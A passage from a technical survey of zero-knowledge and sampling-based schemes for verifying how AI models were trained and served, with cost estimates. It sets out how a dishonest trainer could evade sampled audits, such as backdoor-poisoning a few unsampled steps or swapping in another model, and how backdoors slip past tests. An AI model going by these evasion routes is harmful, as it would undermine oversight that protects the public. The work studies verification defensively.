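Frontier models would need much more memory. The layers of Llama 3.1 405B are about three times as wide as those of the 13-billion-weight model. If peak memory grew in proportion to width, a single layer would need about 180 GB for 2,048 tokens, more than twice what an 80 GB GPU holds. The prover would have to split each layer across several GPUs or keep moving parts of the witness in and out of GPU memory.

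### FlashProve and the easier task of proving answers

FlashProve shows how fast proofs of large models can be when they cover inference rather than training. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports tests on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model that has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token.

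The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, which takes about 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests. Because the prover runs after the model has answered, it can process the prompt and answer together instead of generating the answer again one token at a time. It loads the weights in pieces from about 290 GB of main memory, which lets one H100 handle a 400-billion-weight model. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 MB.

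*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that FlashProve handles 111 tokens per second with 24 requests at a time and 17 with a single request. zkLLM's published time works out to about 2.5 tokens per second on an A100, for a model with 13 billion weights. FlashProve's batched rate is more than 40 times as fast, for a model that uses somewhat more weights per token, but it runs on a newer GPU.

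In most tests, proving took 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, on eight H100s. At the heaviest load, it took 94 times as much. This is a stricter comparison than VeriLoRA's because vLLM is highly optimised, whereas the step without proving in VeriLoRA's comparison processed one text at a time.

One proof covers one request of up to 1,024 tokens. It shows that the weights behind the published commitment produced that answer, and it reveals nothing else about them. A customer needs separate evidence that the commitment belongs to the advertised model. An outside evaluator could provide this by testing a model and confirming that its answers come from the committed weights. The proof contains no information about the training data or procedure.

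A valid proof also does not guarantee that a large model did any useful work. Xia and colleagues cite an attack in which a provider keeps the declared architecture but chooses weights that make the network behave like a much smaller one. The proof is still valid because the committed weights did produce the answer.

The FlashProve team used the proof assistant Lean to write formal proofs that the protocol is sound and zero-knowledge, and to build a slow reference verifier. A faster C++ verifier agreed with the reference on every test proof. But according to Pogorelec, the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all describe the same system.

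### The bill for a $100 million run

The simplest estimate for a frontier run multiplies its cost by the overhead. This assumes that the trainer proves every step and that an hour of proving costs as much as an hour of training. For a run that costs $100 million, three published overheads give very different totals:

| Overhead | Origin | Cost of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | VeriLoRA developers' estimate | $100 billion |
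| 11,100 | Highest figure when remeasured | $1.1 trillion |
| 500,000 | Baker and colleagues' estimate | $50 trillion |

The last figure comes from the 2025 paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, which predates FlashProve. The $1.1 trillion estimate depends on the doubtful baseline discussed above. With an overhead of 550, the proof would still cost $55 billion, or 550 times as much as the training run.

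The figures based on VeriLoRA are also unreliable for another reason, since full pre-training differs from LoRA fine-tuning in ways that push the overhead in both directions. Some of the differences would make it lower:

- **Larger matrices.** Doubling a layer's width quadruples the multiplications in the plain computation but only doubles the number of activations per token that the proof has to cover. Between the smallest and largest models tested by Liao and colleagues, the number of weights rose more than fourfold and the proving time only doubled.
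- **Gradients for every weight.** A LoRA step skips the gradients of the frozen matrices. Computing them makes a plain training step about 1.5 times as long. In a proof they are mostly extra matrix products, which sumcheck handles efficiently.

Other differences would raise the overhead. Pre-training often uses sequences of 8,192 tokens or more, and the number of attention scores per token grows with sequence length. The proof would also have to cover the AdamW optimizer and the links between training steps, and possibly show that thousands of GPUs exchanged the right values.

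Proving the GPUs' floating-point arithmetic would increase the overhead most, since VeriLoRA proves a fixed-point version of the step. Yoon and colleagues report a factor of more than 1,200 for running language models. If that factor also applied to training, a 1,000-fold overhead would become more than a million-fold.

Committing to the updated weights at each step may account for less of the proving time than the LoRA results suggest. FlashProve takes 39 minutes to prepare its commitment to 400 billion weights. Repeating this for a million training steps would take about 650,000 GPU-hours, or about 2 million if the prover also committed to AdamW's two running averages. Even the larger figure is less than a frontier run uses. A pre-training step processes millions of tokens, so most of the proving time would go to the values computed for those tokens.

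### What faster provers and chips could change

An overhead of 1,000 would have to fall a thousandfold before a proof of every step could cost as little as the run itself. FlashProve suggests that better software can achieve part of that reduction. If someone built a prover for training with the same overhead of 72 to 94, proving the $100 million run would cost $7 billion to $9 billion.

Training in a number format that suits the proof system would also help, because the GPUs would produce much of the witness as they trained. This can save no more than the time provers now spend producing the witness. Eliminating that time would make zkLLM at most 1.8 times as fast at 2,048 tokens, and VeriLoRA about 1.2 times as fast.

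Specialized hardware could bring larger gains. Xia and colleagues reviewed twenty accelerators for zero-knowledge proofs, some of which are reportedly more than 1,000 times as fast as an ordinary processor. But provers for large models already run on GPUs, and the advantage over those is much smaller. Two custom chip designs, SZKP and UniZK, are reportedly 12 and 46 times as fast as GPUs. TensorZKP reports a 36-fold speedup on existing GPUs from moving the field arithmetic onto their tensor cores.

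Nobody has shown that these gains carry over to large AI models. Only three of the twenty designs were tested on neural networks, all for image recognition. Nine mainly speed up two operations central to older proof systems, while provers for large models rely on sumcheck and lookups. None was built around lookups, which took about a third of VeriLoRA's proving time.

A custom chip could also be out of date before it reached the market. Within a few years, proof systems have moved from elliptic curves towards hashes and from 256-bit fields to much smaller ones. Xia and colleagues therefore favour programmable designs and the reuse of AI chips that providers already own. In one project that reused AI chips, Google's TPUs matched a GPU system on elliptic-curve arithmetic and were up to 10 times as fast on another common operation.

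The most optimistic assumptions are that a training prover could be as efficient as FlashProve and run 46 times as fast on a custom chip with the same hourly cost as a GPU. The proof would then cost roughly $160 million to $200 million, still more than the training run. Without such advances, a trainer would have to prove only part of the run. If proving a step costs 1,000 times as much as performing it, proving one step in every thousand would cost about as much as the training.

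## Proofs about the finished model instead of the whole run

A trainer can avoid proving every step by proving something about the final weights instead, such as that they give a low loss on certain texts. The work then no longer grows with the number of steps, but the proof supports a weaker claim. A full-run proof shows that a stated procedure, applied to the committed data, produced the model. A proof about the final weights doesn't show this, because many different processes can lead to the same result.

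The one-weight model's only training record had an input of 3 and a desired output of 9, which gives a loss of (3w − 9)² at weight w. A record with an input of −3 and a desired output of −9 gives the same loss at every weight. Training on either record therefore takes the weight through the same values, and nobody can tell from the final weight which record the trainer used. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) proves a general version of this. If two datasets can produce exactly the same updates, training can reach the same set of models from both.

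Exact imitation is hard with realistic data. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) derives limits on how well one dataset can substitute for another, and cites earlier findings that forgeries are hard to make and can be detected. But those earlier findings concern records of the training steps, which an outcome proof doesn't contain.

An outcome proof cannot support claims about the training process itself. For example, the final weights do not reveal how many operations a run used, which the legal thresholds depend on.

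### Optimum vicinity

For some simple types of model, the data and the loss determine a single best model, so the finished model is almost as informative as the training run. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaces the proof of the run with a proof that the committed model is close to the best one.

The method requires a strongly convex loss. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, with no separate valleys where training could get stuck. A strongly convex loss also curves upwards everywhere at a rate of at least some positive number m, so exactly one set of weights, the optimum, has the lowest loss.

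In the one-weight model, the gradient is 18w − 54, which changes by 18 for each unit of weight, so m is 18. The gradient alone gives the distance from w = 2 to the optimum, so nobody has to find the optimum first. The gradient is −18 at w = 2 and must be zero at the optimum, so the optimum is 18/18 = 1 unit away, at w = 3.

With many weights, the same reasoning gives an upper limit on the distance. Let w be the model, w* the optimum, ∇L the gradient of the loss and ‖v‖ the length of a vector v. Strong convexity means that

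(∇L(w) − ∇L(w*)) · (w − w*) ≥ m‖w − w*‖².

The gradient at the optimum is zero, and the product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. If g is the length of ∇L(w), it follows that g‖w − w*‖ ≥ m‖w − w*‖², and therefore

‖w − w*‖ ≤ g/m.

Suppose a model has weights a and b and the loss 5(a − 1)² + (b − 2)². The loss has curvature 10 in the a direction and 2 in the b direction, so m, the smaller of the two, is 2. At a = 1.03 and b = 2.2, the gradient is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. The model is therefore within 0.5/2 = 0.25 of the optimum. The true distance is about 0.20.

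In practice m is usually unknown. Tan and colleagues avoid needing it by using regularisation, a standard technique that adds (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss to discourage large weights. Adding this term to any convex loss makes m at least λ, so the verifier can use the public number λ in place of m. A larger λ gives a tighter limit but can make the model worse.

The prover then has to compute only one gradient, over the whole committed dataset, and show that g/λ is at most a public limit ε. Rounding could make the computed value too small, so the prover computes lower and upper bounds for every intermediate value and compares the final upper bound with ε.

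A small ε also limits how far the model's predictions can differ from those of the optimum. For logistic regression, the predicted probability for a record x can differ by at most 0.25 × ‖x‖ × ε, which is 5 percentage points if ε is 0.01 and ‖x‖ is 20.

### What the experiments showed

The method was partly meant to stop trainers from choosing a convenient seed. Tan and colleagues trained logistic regression with 1,000 seeds on each of five datasets. They counted a prediction as confident if its probability was below 45% or above 55%. Depending on the dataset, at least one seed flipped 1.5 to 13.5% of the confident predictions, so a trainer could have picked the outcome for any one of those records by choosing the seed.

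A strongly convex loss has only one optimum, so the seed can affect the result only if training stops before reaching it. The runs in this attack probably stopped far from the optimum. Other runs in the paper used one of the same datasets and ended so close to the optimum that the seed would have made almost no difference.

Tan and colleagues then drew 1,000 random models within 0.01 of the optimum for each dataset, and none of them flipped a confident prediction. But between 10 and 16% of the borderline predictions flipped in at least one model, which leaves a trainer some control over them.

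The proofs cover logistic regression and support vector machines, another simple kind of classifier, on datasets of 30,162 to 1,048,575 records. For logistic regression, proving took between 13 minutes and 4.9 hours on 16 processor threads, and the proved limit on the model's distance from the optimum was below 0.01 every time. Most of that limit appears to be an allowance for rounding. On the smallest dataset it was 0.0073, while the gradients of 1,000 models trained on the same data put them all within 0.00001 of the optimum. The proof also required one party to send up to 203 GB.

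How much work the method saves depends on the proof system. Tan and colleagues compared it with proving 1,000 passes through the data:

| Model | Reduction in logic gates | Reduction in field multiplications |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 245–246 times | 3.7–4.6 times |
| Support vector machine | 368–370 times | 13–16 times |

They also estimate that the 2023 system of Garg and colleagues would need about 145 hours for 1,000 passes through a dataset similar to the one their own method handled in 4.9 hours, which makes their method about 30 times as fast. This comparison is rough because the two systems use different kinds of proof. The advantage also shrinks with shorter runs, and at the same rates both methods would take equally long for about 34 passes.

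### Why the argument fails for deep networks

The loss of a deep network has many minima, and a small gradient does not show that a good one is near. For example, the loss (w² − 4)² has its minima at w = −2 and w = 2, but its gradient is also zero at w = 0, where the loss is 16 and both minima are 2 units away. Adding a regularisation term (λ/2)w² does not help, because the loss becomes strongly convex only if λ is above 16, and its single minimum is then at the same bad point, w = 0.

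Distance between weights is also a poor measure of similarity between networks. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the function the network computes, so two networks can compute the same function with weights that are far apart. Tan and colleagues say their technique cannot be applied to the neural networks Kaizen handles.

Even a version for deep networks would save little computation on language models. Developers usually train these models on most of their data only once, so computing one gradient over the whole dataset would take about as much work as the training run.

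### Certifying directional sharpness

For neural networks, *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2026) proposes certifying a number that tends to be low in models that generalise well, meaning that their loss on new data is close to their loss on the training data. Many researchers associate good generalisation with flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely raise the training loss, rather than with sharp minima, where small changes raise it a lot.

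Earlier measures of sharpness looked at the final weights only. Directional sharpness tests how the model reacts to a short series of changes:

1. Draw a small random batch from the committed dataset, using a public seed.
2. Measure the sharpness on that batch, which is roughly the length of the gradient multiplied by a small constant.
3. Square the sharpness, divide it by the loss on the batch and record the logarithm.
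4. Update the weights with one step of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that steers towards flat regions.
5. Repeat with new batches, for example five times in all, and take the standard deviation of the recorded values.

A low result means the sharpness stayed steady. Small batches matter because gradients can cancel out. If two records have gradients of 4 and −4, their average is zero and the model looks flat on the full dataset, but a batch with only one record shows the sharpness.

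The certificate shows that the result is below a public threshold τ for the committed model and dataset. It does not prove that the model generalises well, or that the trainer used that dataset to train it. Tan and colleagues assume that someone has authenticated the dataset. The trainer should commit to the model before anyone knows the seed, or they could adjust the weights to suit the chosen batches.

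The theory behind the measure also assumes that the model is close to a minimum with almost no training loss, where a linear approximation of the network is accurate. It further assumes that the loss is smooth and that its gradient vanishes only where the loss is zero. Under these assumptions, Tan and colleagues prove that the expected squared sharpness stays bounded if the minimum is stable under SAM, and that exponential growth implies an unstable minimum.

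This theorem supports the certified number only loosely, so the case for the measure is mainly experimental. The default version of the number is the squared sharpness divided by the loss, and under the theorem's assumptions the expected value of that ratio stays within fixed bounds at both stable and unstable minima.

Tan and colleagues trained a grid of 1,152 image classifiers and tested how closely different measures' rankings of the classifiers matched their ranking by how well they generalised. Directional sharpness had a rank correlation of 0.90 with batches of 16 and 0.81 with batches of 8, where 1 is perfect agreement. The older measures had correlations of 0.58 to 0.64.

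They also compared pairs of models with nearly the same observed accuracy, one sound and one faulty. In one test, the faulty model had a backdoor from 1% poisoned training images. Its directional sharpness was about 16 times that of the sound model, while the older measure was less than twice as high. Directional sharpness also separated the pairs best in tests with wrong labels, misleading visual cues and two small language models. None of the attackers in these tests tried to lower directional sharpness, so the results do not show how hard the measure would be to evade.

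Tan and colleagues estimate that the certificate for VGG-11, the image network used to test Kaizen, would take 88.87 minutes to prove, compared with 118,671 hours for a run of 150 passes. They calculated both figures from Kaizen's published times and ran neither proof. Five SAM steps need about as much work as ten ordinary steps, while the full run needs about as much as 484,000.

### Doubts about sharpness as a measure of quality

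The correlation tests covered only convolutional image classifiers, and the link between flatness and generalisation is weaker elsewhere. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) finds that sharpness does not correlate well with generalisation in modern settings, including transformers, and can instead correlate with the learning rate. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that sharper solutions can appear when models generalise better. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) cites theory and experiments in which sharp minima generalise well. These findings mostly concern the older measures, which did worse than directional sharpness in the 2026 tests.

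Harwani (2026) gives a more direct warning in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, based on small transformers trained to add numbers modulo 97 or 113. Such models often memorise the training examples first and learn the general rule much later. SAM alone produced much flatter models that still only memorised. Weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, led the transformers to learn the rule, and adding SAM made this happen up to four times sooner.

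Harwani also proves that, in a simple two-layer network, a solution that memorises and one that generalises can be equally flat. When the weights are large, the memorising solution is stable even under SAM. Since the directional sharpness certificate tests how a model behaves under SAM steps, a model that has memorised its data might pass it.

A verifier also has to choose τ, and no single value suits every task. Tan and colleagues suggest calibrating τ on models of known quality for the same kind of task, so the verifier needs such models before it can use the certificate to make a decision.

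### zkLLMPoT: a test chosen after the commitment

Testing a finished model on new data is a more direct way to judge it. The risk is that a trainer who knows the test in advance will train the model to pass it. Liang and colleagues avoid this in zkLLMPoT by making the trainer commit first:

1. The auditor chooses what to measure, such as the loss for predicting the next word, and the range of acceptable results.
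2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. The auditor chooses the test sequences and sends them to the trainer.
4. The trainer runs the model on them and proves the result.
5. The auditor accepts the model if the proof is valid and the result is in the acceptable range.

The weights stay hidden, but the architecture, the measure and the test sequences are public. The auditor needs new test sequences for each later version of the model, because the trainer has seen the old ones.

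The auditor can compare the model's loss on two groups of texts to check for unequal treatment, or score its responses to harmful requests. An unusually low loss on one text suggests that the model memorised it during training. This test is the closest the scheme comes to checking what the training data contained, and it gives only statistical evidence.

The acceptable range again needs calibration. Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which further training on biomedical text lowered a model's loss on new biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. An auditor checking a claim of such training could require a loss near 0.99.

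Proving takes 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, on one A100 with a sequence of 512 tokens, compared with the 41 to 59 seconds given earlier for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. Before the first audit, the trainer must also commit to the model, which takes 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models. At the reported rate of 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights, this would take about half an hour for 13 billion. Later audits can reuse the commitment.

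These proving times are sums of separate benchmarks for each type of operation. Liang and colleagues ran the benchmarks on synthetic numbers with the dimensions of real models. In the study that includes the 13-billion-parameter model, they also interpolated the times for the non-linear operations. Nobody has yet reported the time for a complete proof of a real model's loss.

A single sequence of 512 tokens is also a small test. If every sequence took that long, 1,000 sequences would take 11 to 16 hours for the smaller models.

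Although the name is short for "zero knowledge proof of training for large language models", the proved statement includes neither the training data nor the loss used in training. Liang and colleagues warn against treating the certificate as a guarantee of safety or provenance. A trainer could commit to a model downloaded from a competitor and pass the audit with a valid proof. A model with a backdoor would also pass if the trigger did not appear in the test sequences.

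### Limiting how far fine-tuning changed a model

When the starting model is trusted, a verifier may only want to know how much someone has changed it. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) describes proofs that the difference between a committed base model and a fine-tuned one stays within a declared limit. The limit can apply to the overall size of the change, the number of weights changed or the rank of the change. For example, a LoRA update BA, where B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, has rank at most 8. To prove this bound, the prover encodes the difference as a polynomial and shows that it equals a sum of eight simple products at a random point.

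For GPT-2, with 124 million weights, the proofs took 6.2 minutes on one processor core and totaled 1.7 MB. The prototype simulated some of the cryptography, so a real system could take longer. The test for the size of the change also looks too weak. With the paper's settings, it should catch a change 1.5 times the permitted size only about one time in eight, although it reportedly caught the change in 498 of 500 trials.

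A change within the limits can still be harmful. Shang and colleagues therefore recommend testing the model's behaviour as well.

### Which question each scheme answers

| Scheme | Which data? | Which loss? | Which path? | How good a result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-run proof | The committed dataset | The stated loss | Every step | Not covered |
| Optimum vicinity | The model suits the committed data, but other data could give the same model | The stated convex loss | Not covered | Close to the best possible on the training data |
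| Directional sharpness | The test uses the committed data, but training may have used other data | The test uses a stated loss, but training may have used another | Not covered | An indirect sign of how well the model generalises |
| zkLLMPoT | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | The result on the auditor's sequences |
| Fine-tuning integrity | Not covered | Not covered | Only the total change from a committed base model | Not covered |

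## Proving randomly chosen steps of a recorded run

Proving every step of a frontier run takes far more computation than the training itself, while a proof about the finished model doesn't show how it was trained. A compromise is to commit to a record of the whole run and prove only randomly chosen parts of it. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues proposed a system of this kind in June 2026 for models the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Nobody has built it, so most of the figures below are estimates. The design covers only dense pre-training, in which the model uses all its weights for every token. It does not cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or runs spread across several data centres.

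### Recording the run

Before training, the trainer publishes a combined hash of the training specification, the dataset and the starting weights. During training, the GPUs compute Merkle roots of six tensors in every layer: the layer's input and output, the attention mechanism's output, and the query, key and value matrices that attention combines. For a batch of 2,048 tokens, the GPUs hash about 35 GB per step. The trainer publishes the roots in a chain where each entry includes a hash of the previous one, so altering an old entry would change all the later ones.

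The trainer makes all these commitments, and could run one training job while publishing a consistent record of another. The design therefore adds an independent record of network traffic. A large run splits the model and data among many servers, which exchange activations and gradients at every step. The auditor installs network taps, passive devices that copy the traffic on the cables between servers and hash it into Merkle trees. If a sampled number crossed the network, the trainer must later prove that it appears in the trainer's own commitment and at the right place in the tap's record.

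The taps hash their record with SHA-256, which ordinary hardware can compute at network speed but which takes about 7,500 constraints per call inside a proof. The trainer hashes its record with Poseidon, which is slow on ordinary hardware but takes only about 75 constraints per call inside a proof.

The network record has several gaps:

- The taps cannot see traffic between GPUs in the same server.
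- The bytes on the cable depend on the settings of Nvidia's communication library, so someone must first define which bytes belong to which tensor.
- Nobody has yet built an open, formally verified tap that can hash 400 gigabits per second.
- The tap's hashes need a secret key, because an auditor who roughly knew the traffic could otherwise test guesses against them. The basic design shares the key between the trainer and the tap, and it offers no protection if the two collude.

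Programmable network cards with signed firmware could replace the taps at first, but the auditor would then depend on a form of hardware attestation.

The trainer must also be able to reconstruct any step the auditor picks. One copy of the weights takes about 810 GB, so storing the weights from the latest 100 steps takes 81 TB. Storing them from 100,000 steps would take 81 petabytes, even without the optimiser's state. The trainer could instead replay steps from saved checkpoints, or the auditor could challenge each batch of steps before the trainer deletes it. A trainer who cannot produce a sampled step fails the audit, because accepting a substitute step would let a cheating trainer discard the incriminating ones.

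### Answering a challenge

The trainer must not know which parts of the run the auditor will check until the record is final. The main version of the protocol ensures this as follows:

1. Before training, the auditor commits to a secret random seed.
2. The trainer trains the model and publishes the chain of commitments.
3. The auditor signs the last entry, which freezes the record, and then reveals the seed.
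4. The seed determines the steps, layers and tensor entries to check.
5. The trainer reruns the sampled steps and proves that the sampled entries are correct.

The trainer proves one entry of a matrix product using the row of activations and the column of weights that produced it. The proof shows, without revealing any of the numbers, that the row and column come from committed matrices, that multiplying and adding them with the GPU's rounding gives the entry, and that the entry is in the committed output.

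The checking program runs in a zero-knowledge virtual machine (zkVM), a system that can prove that an ordinary program ran correctly. The program checks only the sampled entries and never repeats the whole training step.

### Three types of proof

The genesis proof comes at the start of the run. After the trainer publishes the initial commitment, the auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The trainer runs one training step on them and proves that it followed the specification. This connects the specification to code that runs on the GPUs. The proof does not show where the starting weights came from, so a trainer could train a model elsewhere and declare the result to be the starting weights. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues leave this problem to a later version.

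The prover answers each random challenge with a proof of the chosen training step, either during the run or afterwards. The zkVM can combine the proofs for a step's layers into one file of about 200 kB.

Ex-ante attestations use the running total described earlier to enforce limits that the trainer publishes before the run, such as a maximum number of operations. Unproven steps do not get this check, so the total still depends on sampling and the network record.

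Exceeding a limit on computation should be fairly easy to detect. A model larger than declared would have weight matrices of the wrong shape or a chain of layers that ends in the wrong place. Extra steps would produce extra network messages, which the taps count. If the trainer used α times as much data as declared, a randomly chosen input would belong to the committed dataset with probability 1/α, so Q checks would all miss the fraud with probability α^(−Q). Two checks would catch a tenfold excess about 99% of the time, and 49 checks would catch a 10% excess about as often. The proposal's estimated cost for such an audit is $15,000 to $25,000. The audit would miss any training on machines without taps.

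### How many entries to check

If a fraction f of a tensor's entries is wrong and the auditor checks k entries at random, the probability of missing every error is

(1 − f)ᵏ.

If the error rate is 1%, the chance that 4,605 random checks all miss the errors is about 10⁻²⁰. Getting the same assurance for an error rate of 0.1% takes ten times as many checks. Attention outputs get only 500 checks each, because every check has to recompute attention over the whole sequence. With 500 checks, the chance of missing a 1% error rate is 0.7%.

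The figure of 10⁻²⁰ applies to one tensor in one step, and only if at least 1% of its entries are wrong. A 2,048 × 16,384 matrix has about 34 million entries, so 1% is more than 300,000. If the trainer changed only 1,000 entries, 4,605 checks would miss the change 87% of the time. Later layers would do correct arithmetic on the altered values, so the auditor would find no errors there.

### The estimated cost

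Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a full step of a 405-billion-weight model needs about 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints. They assume that each GPU proves a million constraints per second, which they say may be optimistic, and costs $2 an hour. Their example of a mixed set of challenges for a run of 100,000 steps is:

| Challenge | Proving time on 1,024 GPUs | Cost each | Number | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
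| One operation | 20 s | $12 | 10,000 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 1.8 min | $60 | 500 | $30,000 |
| Six layers in a row, forward or backward | 11 min | $360 | 100 | $36,000 |
| Full step | 7 h | $14,000 | 10 | $140,000 |
| All challenges | | | 10,610 | $326,000 |

That is about 0.3% of a $100 million training budget. Making the arithmetic repeatable would add 1.6 to 8.2%, and hashing the tensors would add 0.5 to 1.5%, for a total of roughly 2 to 10%.

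The total is low because the system proves very little of the run. One H100 running at 40% of its peak speed could perform a training step on 2,048 tokens in about 13 seconds. Proving that step would take 26 million GPU-seconds, about two million times as much GPU time, even though the proof checks only a sample of the entries.

The estimate for a full step also covers only 2,048 tokens. If Llama 3.1 405B's 3.8 × 10²⁵ training operations were divided among 100,000 steps, each step would process about 156 million tokens. A larger batch does not increase the number of sampled entries, but each entry of a weight gradient is a sum over all the tokens in the batch. By the proposal's accounting, proving the same number of gradient entries for the full batch would take about 2,200 times as many constraints. The auditor could instead sample small groups of tokens within each step, but could then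 miss tampering that affects only a few groups.

### Tampering with only a few steps

The sampling formula also applies to the choice of steps. Suppose the auditor makes 1,000 full-step challenges in a run of 100,000 steps, at a cost of $14 million, and always detects tampering in a sampled step.

| Steps with tampering | Chance that the sample misses all of them |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | 0.004% |
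| 100 | 37% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 1 | 99% |

If ten steps had been tampered with, the auditor would have to challenge about 37,000 steps to have a 99% chance of catching at least one of them. At $14,000 each, the proofs would cost more than $500 million, five times as much as the training.

The $326,000 mix gives much weaker protection. If 1,000 steps were tampered with, its ten full-step proofs would have only a 10% chance of including any of them. About 100 of the 10,000 single-operation checks would fall on tampered steps, but each step contains about 2,600 matrix products. If the trainer altered one product in each tampered step, these checks would have about a 4% chance of finding an altered product.

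Ten steps are a tiny part of the run, but they would process about 1.6 billion tokens at the batch size above. A dishonest trainer could fill them with text that trains the model to misbehave when a certain phrase appears in its input. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, name poisoned data and backdoors among the attacks that verification should prevent. The paper does not measure how few steps such an attack needs. Later training on clean data might weaken the attack, but the trainer could reduce that risk by tampering near the end of the run.

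Even when successive steps are linked, an auditor who checks only a sample can miss a false step. The links fix the order of the steps, and the proof of a sampled step shows that it began with the weights the trainer committed to after the previous step, so the trainer cannot invent a harmless step after learning which one the auditor picked. But nobody checks the arithmetic of the unsampled steps. If step 500 is not sampled, the trainer can alter the weights there and commit to the altered version. Step 501 can then start from those weights and follow the rules, and every later check will succeed. In a recursive proof such as Kaizen's, by contrast, one false step would prevent the trainer from producing a valid final proof.

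The trainer could even replace the entire model in a single step that the auditor doesn't sample. The auditor could prevent this by checking a few thousand entries of the weight update at every step. At the proposal's constraint counts, the proofs for 100,000 steps would cost about $3,000. The trainer could still make up a gradient, but AdamW limits how far a single update can move each weight.

### What remains to be solved

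Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list thirteen open problems. They estimate that a working prototype would take about three years and custom verification chips six to ten. Three problems are critical: making attention repeatable without slowing training much, matching network bytes to tensors, and proving backpropagation, which computes gradients.

Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation in native floating-point arithmetic for a model with at least a million weights. One passage in the paper makes this claim without limiting it to floating point, but fixed-point proofs already exist for networks of 10 to 12 million weights (zkDL, Kaizen and SUMMER) and for LoRA fine-tuning of much larger models (VeriLoRA).

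Extending the design beyond dense pre-training would require further proofs. During training, a mixture-of-experts model routes each token to particular weights, so the trainer would have to commit to these routing choices and prove them. In reinforcement learning, the model generates some of its own training data, and the proof would have to cover that process too.

One of the paper's three authors has since sought funding to continue the theoretical work. The Manifund application, *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), says the most likely failure is finding only secure protocols that cost too much or affordable ones that attackers can defeat. The wider field is also at an early stage. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a research meeting that FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety hosted in May, lists evidence of how much computation training used as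 a direction for future research.

### Repeating steps without a proof

An auditor with access to the data and weights can repeat the training and compare the results. In Srivastava and colleagues' method, the auditor repeats the entire run and hashes the weights at the same intervals as the trainer. If the Merkle roots of the two sets of hashes differ, the parties compare their trees from the top down until they find the first interval where they disagree. With 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons. A judge with little computing power can then check only that interval.

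This method can catch a change in a single step if at least one auditor is honest. In tests, auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long as ordinary training. The auditor copies some of the trainer's rounding choices, as described earlier, which leaves a small loophole. A trainer who knows the auditor's type of GPU could vary those choices and pick the resulting model they prefer. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this would not let the trainer insert a backdoor of their choice, because every candidate model must still come from the agreed data and settings.

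Other designs rerun only a sample of the training. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer divides the run into segments and commits to the weights at the start and end of each. A random value that appears only after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain, selects the segments to check. The verifier reruns each selected segment and measures how far the result is from the committed end weights, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. In *OVIG* (2026), a committee reruns random intervals, and the trainer gets paid only if every result is within an error limit based on earlier measurements. These tolerances make exact repeatability unnecessary but leave room for small deliberate changes.

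An auditor can check some steps with higher probability than others. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes checks on fine-tuning services that customers can concentrate on the attacks that worry them most, without the trainer knowing their priorities in advance. Concentrating checks could improve the odds of catching brief tampering if the auditor had good reason to suspect a certain part of the run.

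Repeating a step costs much less than proving it. In a $100 million run of 100,000 steps, repeating one step with its full batch costs about $1,000, so repeating 1,000 would cost about $1 million. If ten steps were tampered with, a 99% chance of catching it would require repeating 37,000 steps, at a cost of $37 million. Repeating the whole run would check every step and cost $100 million.

### The sealed room and the proof

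*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya) describes a way to repeat sampled computations without showing the verifier the data or weights. The design comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, and is meant for agreements between rival states. Network taps hash the traffic entering and leaving a group of servers and send the verifier only the hashes, while the prover keeps the traffic. When the verifier challenges a random part of the record, the prover sends that part to a sealed, guarded room in its own data centre.

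The room contains at least three independent computer clusters: one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster repeats the computation, and a result leaves the room only if all the clusters' results match. Fibre-optic splitters, which both sides can inspect, feed the same inputs to every cluster and let both sides see everything that leaves the room.

No state has to trust another state's AI chips, or even the complex chips in its own cluster. Ordinary GPUs do the heavy computation without access to the result the prover claimed, so a rigged GPU cannot simply return the expected answer. A much simpler trusted device then compares the GPUs' result with the claimed one.

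Cankaya's worked example is of servers answering a user's request. Training is harder to monitor because the servers exchange far more data. The monitored group might have to include the entire training cluster, or the taps would have to handle much faster internal networks.

In this design, zero-knowledge proofs are the fallback that would replace the room if they became practical. Sampling already makes them look feasible for checking a model's answers. Cankaya calculates that 100 proving GPUs in a fleet of 200,000 could make about 11,000 zkLLM proofs a day. If all of them passed, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of requests broke the rules. That guarantee is more useful for separate requests than for training, where tampering with one step changes the starting point of every later step.

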